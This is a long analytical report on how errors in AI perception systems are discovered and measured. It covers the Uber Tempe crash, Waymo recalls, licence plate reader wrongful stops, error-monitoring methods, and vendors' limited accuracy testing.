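| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
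| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away, and the software tracked her until the crash. Misidentifying her need not have been fatal by itself, because her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, whatever label the software gave her. But each time the software changed the label, it discarded those positions and treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted a little longer, the software assumed that she was travelling along the next lane, as a car or cyclist there normally would.

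Even a correct label might not have helped if it had come late. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, unless they were near a crossing. It could predict from people's movement that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and gives this as a reason the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

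A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that the car could have stopped in time if, 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had predicted that Herzberg was crossing, even though it mislabelled her as a bicycle in the next lane. The car was then about 46 metres from her. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by at most 5 m/s² each second. From 44.6 mph, the car would have travelled about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 metres before it stopped, a total of 42 metres.

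Uber's software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make a car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Like a high alert threshold, the delay reduced false alarms but weakened the response to real hazards.

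After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was still travelling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel.

This last part of the rule is hard to defend, because a slower collision is much less likely to kill. Police determined that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road, harder than Uber's software allowed. If it had braked that hard as soon as the software detected the emergency, and the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 20 mph.

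Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the companies expected the two systems to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably optimistic.

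The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors.

Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't prevent the collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is a large improvement, but Uber's engineers knew which crash the new software had to avoid.

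### Hazards that Waymo's cars detected

Waymo runs driverless taxis. When it decides that a safety defect requires a recall, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Such a recall is usually a software update and is unrelated to a detector's recall. Waymo writes the reports itself, and they are only a few pages long. In all six cited here, it left the field for the cause empty or marked it "NR" (not reported), though its description of the defect sometimes explains what happened.

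Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a case in which the software detected a hazard but did not respond strongly enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that was potentially too deep to drive through, but it slowed down and kept going. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

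This looks like purely a planning error, but the word "potentially" leaves some doubt. A taxi would be useless if it stopped at every puddle, so the software has to judge how deep the water is, and Waymo doesn't report the software's estimate of the depth.

In the school bus failures, Waymo's taxis also responded correctly at first. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they stopped, or began to stop, for buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but then drove on too early. The software had a feature to keep taxis from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. This version sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was in the bus's way and drove it past the bus. The feature had not caused this problem before, so it could have passed earlier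 tests.

Waymo updated its cars in November 2025, but the violations continued. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 illegal passings, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software. Waymo's filing links only 12 traffic citations to the August change, so some of the 19 may have had another cause.

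A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the NTSB is investigating a passing from January 2026. That investigation may eventually produce a timeline as detailed as the one for Tempe.

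In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the crash to a wrong prediction of where the pickup would go. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's cars run the same software and tend to make the same mistakes, whereas two human drivers might well have judged the scene differently.

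A crash on 8 May 2026 resembles the one in Tempe more closely. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car news site AutoSpies' summary of a later filing, describes a taxi that correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic. Passing cars then hid the officer, and the taxi drove into the junction and hit another vehicle. The software may have dropped the officer's instruction once he was out of sight, much as Uber's software dropped Herzberg's earlier positions, but the summary doesn't describe the mechanism.

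### Where the filings leave the cause open

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required the pole to stand within the boundaries of the road and in the car's intended path, with no other objects nearby that the car would avoid. The map also had to lack a hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and the perception system had to give the pole a "low damage score".

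Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the software could have mistaken the pole for something soft, which would be a recognition error, or recognised it correctly and applied a score that was too low for poles. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, asks how such a score got through peer review, simulation and road testing, which Waymo's filing doesn't explain.

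Waymo is even less specific about why its cars hit gates and chains. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers seven collisions that NHTSA had asked about and nine more that the company reported, all between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, without saying which. Both are plausible, since a thin chain across a road is hard to see, while a car that hit a closed gate may have detected it and responded badly.

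Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers failures in freeway construction zones. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Its update changed both the recognition and the priorities, so even complete success would not have shown which was at fault.

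The update did not fully solve the problem. Waymo returned to the freeways on 25 June. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three of its cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the latest incidents had come after corrective actions. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended its freeway service in other states too.

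The last two recalls in the table date from November 2026.

| Filing or source | Hazard | Vehicles | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 24E-013 | Pickup towed at an angle | 444 | Two collisions with the same pickup |
| Waymo, 24E-049 | Utility pole | 672 | A collision |
| Waymo, 25E-034 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | Repeated collisions |
| Waymo, 25E084 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Monitoring of cars in service |
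| Waymo, 26E026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | One car that drove on into flood water |
| Waymo, 26E035 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 incidents in two states |
| AutoSpies | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents in six weeks |
| AutoSpies | An officer's hand signals | 4,488 | A collision |

Later recalls cover more vehicles mainly because the fleet has grown, since each recall includes every car with the affected software or capability. The size of a recall doesn't measure how serious or frequent the fault was.

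### The moon as a traffic light

In July 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video in which his car's display kept showing a yellow traffic light where there was a yellow moon low over the road. He said the car kept trying to slow down. The mistake is understandable in a single frame, because both are small yellow discs against a darker background, and a system trained to find traffic lights may have no label for the moon. Over several seconds, however, a traffic light gets larger and moves up through the picture as the car approaches, while the moon stays the same size.

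The video is much weaker evidence than the NTSB's timeline because it shows what appeared on the display, but not the confidence score, the estimated distance or whether the supposed light caused the braking.

Federal investigators have been looking at more serious incidents, including 58 reports that led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's self-driving technology, according to BGR. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the agency had also opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin. Opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect, and some of the 58 incidents may have been unrelated to recognition.

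### What crash rates leave out

Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox all claim that their technology is safer than human drivers, and Waymo has published the most detailed figures. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* gives the company's estimates up to the end of 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 83% fewer that set off airbags and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo also claims to be 13 times safer in crashes with pedestrians, based on 170 million driverless miles. This is probably much the same result, since a 92% reduction is a factor of about 12.5.

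These are the company's own estimates, but outside checks broadly support them. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, somebody crashed into a moving one. The descriptions come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA, so they may favour its cars, but a rear-end collision is hard to misrepresent. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

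This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same roads. It is much weaker evidence about rare misreadings. If a particular misreading had caused two of the 78 serious crashes, eliminating it would have lowered the total by less than 3%, well within the variation expected by chance. Most of the failures in Waymo's recent recalls would not appear in these figures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, so a hundred more such incidents would have left its crash rate unchanged, even though the school bus fault could have killed a child stepping out from behind a bus.

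An average over 170 million miles also combines many versions of the software. One release introduced the school bus fault after Waymo had built up much of its safety record, so no one could have predicted the fault from that record. Waymo can fairly reply that human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and its safety board considered how often they do before deciding on the recall. That comparison is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road, but engineers still have to find and fix the fault.

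Uber's crash record before the Tempe crash would have looked reassuring too. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. They had covered far fewer miles than Waymo's have now, so Uber's record is weaker evidence than Waymo's. But no one could have learned from Uber's figures that its software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing.

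## How do failures come to light, and how many do not?

The NTSB investigates serious crashes whether or not anybody complains, and its investigators can read the car's recordings. No agency routinely investigates misread number plates or false bear alerts. Such failures usually become public only if somebody has a reason to look for them and the means to publish the result.

### Who finds the failures

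The person harmed is often the one who makes a failure public. Amadeus Purcell says that police in Reidsville, North Carolina, relied on a plate reader photograph when they wrongly accused him of reckless driving in August 2026. A Wendy's receipt in his car placed him elsewhere. Police in Minnesota surrounded a Range Rover that Joel Feder had borrowed, and because he is a journalist, he could publish his own account. A driver without evidence or an audience may never get a story into the news.

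Customers know more about failures than any single driver because they see all their alerts and can check the outcomes, but they have little reason to publicise a bad purchase. Roseville's police counted their own misreads, and the public learned of the 71% figure after Business Insider obtained the records.

Official inspectors can demand records and interview staff, as Maryland's inspector general did after Kenwood. Most inspections follow an incident that is already public, but a Seattle ordinance requires the city's inspector general to review the police's use of surveillance technology every year. Even so, the Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2023) covered plate readers for 2021 and 2022 together and appeared in September 2023.

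Outsiders can also test a product if they can put their own images into it, as Wired did with its 40,000 animal pictures. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) describes a way to find out why a vision-language model left an important object out of its description, without access to the model's internals. The researchers asked the model whether it could see anything near a landmark close to the missing object. If it couldn't, they recorded a detection error. If it could, they asked it to name the object. A wrong name was a recognition error, and a correct name meant that the model had recognised the object but not mentioned it. The same questions could show whether the Blink camera's model failed to detect the clown mask in Maine or just left it out.

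### The catalogue of wrongful stops

The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) collects plate reader errors in the United States from media reports and court records, building on tallies by CBS News and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It includes only errors by fixed cameras and leaves out those by traffic cameras, toll cameras and readers mounted on police cars.

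The text gives a count of at least 27 cases since 2018, but the list below it has grown to 37 entries. The institute published the count in July 2026, and only six of the ten extra entries date from that month or later. The other four are presumably older cases that the institute found afterwards or counts differently. One entry represents all the misreads Roseville counted, none of which led to a stop, according to the city.

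In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at people before realising the error. The institute attributes about a third of the mistakes to machines, such as the camera in Morristown, Tennessee, that read the letter O as a zero. In the rest, officers entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed them.

That division depends on some debatable judgements. The list describes the two Range Rover stops as misreads, although Flock says its software found exactly the characters on the hotlist. In San Diego, officers had no plate number and searched for a red Alfa Romeo by its appearance. The system returned a different red Alfa Romeo five miles from the crime, and a passenger spent nearly a month in jail. The institute treats this as human error, but one could also blame software that presents a car of the same model and colour as a hit.

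The institute also represents residents of San Jose, California, and Norfolk, Virginia, who are suing over their cities' plate reader networks, so it has an interest in showing that errors are common and dangerous. The entries link to their original sources, so readers can check them. But the share of entries with guns drawn probably overstates how often police draw guns in wrongful stops, because a stop at gunpoint is far more likely to reach a newspaper or a court than a brief, polite one.

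### 161 alerts in Los Angeles

The institute says its count is probably too low, and an audit in Los Angeles suggests how large the gap could be. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) reports 161 correct plate matches in August and September 2025 for cars that turned out not to be stolen. That is more than four times the number of entries in the catalogue for the whole country since 2018.

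The two counts measure different things. The Los Angeles alerts came from cameras inside police cars, and the catalogue excludes those cameras. The audit also counts investigated alerts rather than stops, although 404 Media and others reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people.

The inspector general's explanation is that agencies update their records late, so a car can stay on the hotlist after its owner has got it back. A car on the state's list stays there until the agency that entered it removes it, and the county sheriff's entries don't expire automatically either. The Los Angeles police's own manual entries expire after three days. According to 404 Media, the department responded that the delays were generally outside its control, for instance because another police force or the owner had not cleared the plate. This is plausible, but the audit doesn't break down the 161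 by who was responsible.

The audit contains several totals, and the 161 alerts look trivial or alarming depending on which one they are compared with.

| Compared with | Total | The 161 alerts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Plate reads by all the department's cameras | 210,568,103 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Alerts from in-car cameras, including duplicates | 50,183 | 0.3% |
| Different plates in those alerts | 5,911 | 2.7% |
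| Alerts recorded as either "recovered" or "not stolen" | 498 | 32% |

Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* used the last of these four comparisons and reported that Flock had a 32.3% error rate. The arithmetic is right, but the alerts came from cameras made by Axon, not Flock, and those cameras had read the plates correctly. The figure also leaves out 68 alerts that led to arrests. If none of those alerts were for any of the 337 recovered cars, including them lowers the figure to about 28%. Still, this comparison is the most useful of the four for an officer about to act on a stolen-car alert.

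The first comparison is the least useful because the reads come from every camera and the outcomes from only one type. The application for the roof-mounted cameras doesn't record what officers did. The in-car application does, but it enters "no action taken" if an officer selects nothing. It recorded that outcome for 4,575 of the 5,911 plates, which could include wrongful stops that officers failed to record. The audit acknowledges that cameras misread letters and numbers but doesn't count the misreads. It warns that the data are neither complete nor accurate enough to measure all outcomes, and it recommends a standard way to document stops.

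The department let its Flock contract lapse when the audit came out.

### Oak Park's monthly reports

The Institute for Justice found only one place, the village of Oak Park near Chicago, that published regular reports of license plate reader errors. According to the Village of Oak Park's *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers* (2025), police gave a citizens' oversight committee data on all stops every month.

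Barnhart (2024), in *May 2024 Flock Analysis*, reported to the village board that in the first 21 months the village's eight cameras had scanned more than five million plates and police had made 37 stops. Of these, 32 were for stolen cars, and in 15 of the 32 (47%) the car was no longer stolen but the state's data hadn't been updated. With only 32 stops, the long-run share could plausibly be between 31% and 64%. That range includes the 32% from Los Angeles, so two very different police forces got roughly similar results. Both figures suggest that outdated lists are a much more common problem than a few dozen news stories would imply.

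Barnhart chaired the committee and was arguing for an end to the contract, but his numbers came from the police. He also reported that the committee had received no complaints about the 15 stops. Most of the drivers didn't live in Oak Park and probably didn't know they could complain. All the people in the wrongly stopped cars were Black, except in one case where police gave the race as unknown, and Barnhart thought many would prefer to avoid further contact with the authorities. If the village had relied on complaints, it would have concluded that its cameras caused no wrongful stops.

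Counting stops misses errors that don't lead to a stop. In the first four months of 2024, police reported no stops, and therefore no wrongful ones, although the cameras had raised alerts for 140 stolen cars. The list could have been just as outdated as before. The village ended the contract on 5 August 2025, according to the Village of Oak Park's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025). That also ended this source of figures.

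### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database covers AI failures of every kind. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event into a numbered incident. The Kenwood case is *Incident 1250*, with three press reports attached. Editors can add later cases involving the same system, causes and harms as "variants" of the first, even without outside press coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that collects incidents from news sources automatically.

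Grouping the reports prevents the database from counting Kenwood three times, but the entry is only as good as the early coverage. Its description omits that reviewers had cancelled the alert. Software classified the incident as a lack of capability or robustness, with AI as the main cause, so someone who tallied causes from the database would miss the human part of the failure.

Counting incidents can mislead in other ways. The institute's catalogue has one entry for a Colorado driver whom police pulled over repeatedly, but two for separate errors in Espanola, New Mexico, in the same month. Journalists also choose striking incidents to report. The database has 27 reports about a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall in 2016, but only one about the false gun alert at Parkville High School.

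Neither collection can give an error rate, because neither includes successful uses. Flock advertises more than 20 billion plate reads a month. Dividing the catalogue's 37 entries by the number of reads since 2018 would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because nobody knows how many other errors went unreported.

Missed detections are almost entirely absent from the 37 entries. None concerns a wanted car that passed a camera without an alert, because the police don't learn of such a miss and the car's owner has no reason to blame the camera.

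When testers label every image in advance, they can see the misses too. *MonitorVLM* (2025) tested a model that looks for safety violations in mines on 2,055 labelled samples. The model produced 95 false alarms and 148 misses, which include cases where it named the wrong rule. About two-thirds of the samples showed a violation, far more than a real mine should, so the ratio of false alarms to misses would differ in use. A catalogue of public complaints would probably have included some of the false alarms but hardly any of the misses.

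### Rules that flag impossible outputs

Operators can find some errors in the system's own output, without waiting for complaints. If a detector reports a car in one video frame, nothing in the next and the same car in the third, it has almost certainly made a mistake in at least one of those frames. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turned such observations into short programs that check a model's output. They tested four such programs on vehicle detectors and manually checked 50 randomly chosen cases that each had flagged.

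| Rule | What it flags | Flagged cases that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle that vanishes briefly and returns | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle that appears only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicles in almost the same place | 100% |
| Agree | A vehicle that the lidar reports and the camera does not | 98% |

Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. Some of the errors they found had higher confidence scores than 94% of all detections, so a search for low scores would have missed them.

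The rules also helped to improve the detector. If the detector missed a car in one frame, the software could work out the car's position from the neighbouring frames and add it to the training data. After the detector was retrained on 1,000 frames from a street at night, none of them labelled by hand, its mean average precision (a standard measure from 0 to 100) rose from 34.4 to 49.9. The rules would have less to correct with a stronger modern detector.

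The percentages in the table are precision, not recall, so they don't show what share of all errors the rules catch. An object that the detector misses in every frame never flickers, so checking for flicker would not reveal the error. None of these rules would flag a chip bag that the detector identifies as a gun in every frame, either.

Other rules can use knowledge about the world. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that some companies check whether each of their models' outputs appears about as often as it should. A camera maker could compare its tornado alerts with official weather warnings. A police force could flag any hotlist entry that matches several different plates in a week. That check might have exposed the entry "34 DTM" before Feder's stop, since police were also tracking four other cars whose plates fit it. Writing every rule by hand takes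 effort, so *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) proposed software that learns the usual sizes and speeds of objects and ranks unusual cases for a person to check.

Engineers now also build such rules into the product. *Albireo* (2026) attributes flicker to brief obstructions, changes in lighting, blur and changes in an object's apparent size. Its software keeps a vanished object in the output for up to two detector runs in a row if the last real detection scored at least 0.5. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system with weapon detection that waits for the same result in several frames, because alarms from single frames would make it unusable. These rules are sensible, but they also remove the inconsistencies that would have revealed the errors. An operator who wants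 to learn from those errors has to store the raw detections as well.

Checking outputs for contradictions doesn't help when the detector misses an object and produces no output for it. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) describe a monitor that summarises the activity inside the detector's network over several lidar frames and estimates whether the detector has just missed a road user ahead. They tested it on 6,019 frames, 918 of which contained a miss.

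When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also flagged 76% of the frames without one. Only about 18% of the flagged frames would contain a miss, barely more than the 15% in a random selection. At a stricter setting that catches half of the frames with a miss, the share rises to about 27%. Even this is too weak to warn a moving car, but a developer who can review only a few hundred frames would find misses nearly twice as fast as by choosing frames at random. The detector's highest confidence score predicted misses worse than chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects.

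### Searching for groups of images with high error

Single errors are hard to act on, so developers look for what the errors have in common. *HiBug2* (2025) calls a group of failures with shared visual features an error slice and describes two ways to find one. Software can group similar-looking failures and then try to describe each group, but these groups often make little sense. Alternatively, it can first tag the images with features such as "night" or "partly hidden" and then look for combinations of tags with many errors.

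*VISLIX* (2025) takes the first approach and shows why an object's surroundings matter. A detector had made errors on some barrels, and the researchers found the likely reason only when they looked at more of the image and saw that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits the condition, and the software keeps the condition only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. In a test on detectors, 73% of the top ten results were correct, against 63% for the best earlier method. To build that test, three experts defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these kinds and to 21 others for another task.

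The National Physical Laboratory did the same type of search when it broke down false face matches by sex and ethnicity, with the groups chosen in advance. Automated methods can suggest groups that nobody would have listed, but they need labelled images and can't find a group that isn't in the data. For example, a search won't reveal that a company's camera mistakes people sweeping in brown clothes for bears if the company's labelled images don't include such people.

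### Checking the cases that raised no alert

The direct way to find missed detections is to have people examine images in which the system reported nothing. There are usually too many to check them all, so an operator has to take a sample. The operator can sample the most suspicious images more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards.

| Score of the images without an alert | Images | Checked | Guns found | Estimated missed guns |
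|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Low | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each checked image in the first row represents ten images, so the five guns found there give an estimate of 50. Each checked image in the second row represents 990. Finding no guns there is far less reassuring than it looks, because a single one would have raised the total estimate from 50 to 1,040.

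*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used this kind of weighting on text, in a search for pregnant people in police crash reports. Reviewers read 28 reports the model had marked negative and found one it had missed. After weighting, that one represented about 5 missed reports and the other 27 represented about 1,477 correct negatives, so about 99.7% of the model's negative answers were right, though this estimate is uncertain because it depends on a single miss.

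*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows the problem with having a second model check the sample to save labour. If one item in 1,000 is a real case and the second model wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of the cases it reports are false. People would have to confirm each reported case, and they would still not see those that both models missed.

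Privacy rules can limit the time available to check images that recognition software rejects. In Victoria, the traffic camera contractor must normally delete these images within 24 hours, so it has to set aside a sample for monitoring before then.

The main obstacle to measuring how many targets a system misses is that the targets are rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 real cases are enough to estimate a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points, but notes that finding them may be the hard part. If one image in 1,000 showed a gun, a random sample would need about 100,000 images to contain 100 with guns, and guns are far rarer than that on most school cameras.

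## What had been tested before these systems were used, and who required it?

Counting errors in live use is slow, and drivers, shoppers and students suffer the effects in the meantime. Buyers could instead insist on test results before they switch a system on. But for many of the systems described so far, the public can't see what tests were done beforehand, which images the testers used or how many errors they found.

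Little is public about how school gun detectors were tested. ZeroEyes's total of more than 1,000 guns and Baltimore County's alert counts come from live use, not from a test with known answers. A school deciding whether to buy a detector could not have used these numbers to predict whether the system would mistake a clarinet or a bag of chips for a gun.

British police face matching is better documented, but the published tests came late. The National Physical Laboratory published its results for the national database software in 2025, and they covered a 2020 version that police were already using.

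Using an outside laboratory doesn't guarantee honest reporting either. Evolv, which sells metal detectors with AI software, publicised results from a laboratory at the University of Southern Mississippi. The BBC and IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, reported that the laboratory had colluded with Evolv to hide negative findings, according to *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products* (Stanley, 2024), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union.

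### Flock's three accuracy figures

Flock's published figures, as listed by Red Banyan, are that its plate readers capture more than 98% of passing plates, read more than 96% of characters correctly and identify more than 97% of issuing states correctly. Even if all three figures are true, they could be of little use to a police force.

One problem is the unit. A dispatcher needs to know how many alerts are right, and none of the three figures gives that. They don't directly give the share of cars that the system reads completely correctly either. With independent errors, that share for a seven-character plate would be

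$$0.98 \times 0.96^7 \times 0.97 \approx 0.71.$$

It is a coincidence that 71% of Roseville's alerts were wrong. As with the 96% alone, the true share is higher if the errors cluster on a few plates, but a buyer can't tell by how much.

The figures also apply to what Flock calls "optimal deployment conditions", according to Red Banyan. Flock says Roseville's cameras did not meet its recommendations, so the published figures did not apply there.

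Flock has not published its method or the number of plates it tested. If a system reads 96 of 100 plates correctly, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be from 90% to 98%. With 9,600 of 10,000, the range is less than one percentage point wide.

According to APH Networks, the independent evaluations that Flock cites tested how well the cameras count vehicles and sort them into types (92% correct), not how well they read plates.

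### The dispute over independent tests

IPVM has published rankings of plate readers from seven brands other than Flock, including Motorola and Axis. IPVM says it repeatedly offered to pay full price for Flock's products and that Flock blocked the purchase each time. According to a summary of press coverage on thenote.app, IPVM tested Flock's readers in 2021 and found significant inaccuracies, and Flock blocked further tests after that. If so, Flock already knew about those results when it refused further testing.

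Flock's spokesperson told a Texas newspaper that IPVM tested cameras in an indoor laboratory in Philadelphia. She later corrected herself, saying the tests were not indoors. IPVM replied that it had never tested anything in Philadelphia and that it tests outdoors, in varying light and weather and at different angles and speeds.

Flock stood by its main objection that a controlled test at a single point in time doesn't reflect conditions in a city like Fort Worth. Its marketing chief added that the company sells a citywide system rather than a camera. She said the plate readers, gunshot sensors and shared data work together, and the software improves over time, so a test of "pixels and camera resolution" misses most of the product.

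Flock is right that results from one street may not carry over to another, but that objection also applies to its own figures from optimal conditions, and it is a reason to test in Fort Worth. The argument about the wider system seems weaker to me, because a network that shares plate reads between towns also shares the misreads. IPVM asked whether Flock would allow a joint test with a police agency or a community, and says it got no answer.

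Vendors can refuse tests partly because they now sell their products as cloud services. IPVM's research director, Conor Healy, told Stanley that these services give the vendor central control over the equipment, whereas a tester could buy a traditional camera. Stanley argues that cities should not adopt surveillance technology without an independent test. A city has more leverage than a trade publication, since it can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't allow a test. It can also count errors on its own cameras, as Roseville eventually did.

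### What Queensland's ministers answered

Queensland's transport department tested its phone and seatbelt cameras before using them. It ran fixed and portable cameras for several months and examined thousands of images, including some taken in glare and bad weather, according to a reply quoted in the Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences*. The department also described accuracy checks before and during deployments. It would not release the details, some of which it said were commercially sensitive or belonged to the supplier, Acusensus.

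In March 2024, a member of the state parliament asked whether the cameras met international safety standards. The transport minister replied that they had passed "rigorous testing" against the contract requirements during the 2021 tender. The 14 items he listed in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 231* (2024) include date formats, data security, staff background checks and the safety of the infrared lamp. None covers whether the software can recognise a phone or a seatbelt, although the member had not asked about that.

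In February 2025, Michael Berkman, another member, asked for the false positive and false negative rates from the accuracy tests. A new transport minister, Brent Mickelberg, gave no rates in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025). He wrote that his department no longer held the procedures for seatbelt enforcement and could no longer share them, and he referred Berkman to the Treasurer. Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice* (2025) records that Berkman put the question to the Treasurer on 2 April. In May 2026, *Harnessing AI* (Brown and Raj, 2026), an article in a Queensland law journal, still said that the false positive and false negative rates of Acusensus's systems were not publicly available.

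Research from other countries doesn't fill the gap. Brown and Raj cite studies of similar seatbelt cameras with average accuracies between 91.9% and 98.9%. The study with the lowest figure left out images taken between noon and 3 p.m. because of reflected sunlight, so even that figure may be too high for a camera that works all day. Nearly three-quarters of Queensland's seatbelt fines are for belts worn incorrectly, not for missing belts. A test that only checked whether a belt was present would not measure how well the system detects incorrectly worn ones.

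Queensland requires a test whenever somebody installs or repairs a camera or changes its software. But the test follows the manufacturer's specifications, so the supplier largely decides what counts as working correctly. Testers check speed cameras more strictly, using vehicles travelling at known speeds, and every speed camera has a calibration certificate. They could check seatbelt cameras in much the same way, by having volunteers drive past with their belts in known positions.

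### A pilot that nobody measured

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used live face matching to look for people it suspected of theft and other crimes. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company. The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid had obtained no accuracy tests from either of its two vendors. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and the second vendor's alerts carried a warning that a match was only "PROBABLE".

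Rite Aid began with a pilot in a few stores but did not measure the rate of false alerts there. After the pilot, an internal presentation in favor of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

The second vendor's software let employees record the outcome of each alert, for example as a "Bad Match". Rite Aid's policy required this for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of them. Without those outcomes, the company couldn't calculate the system's precision.

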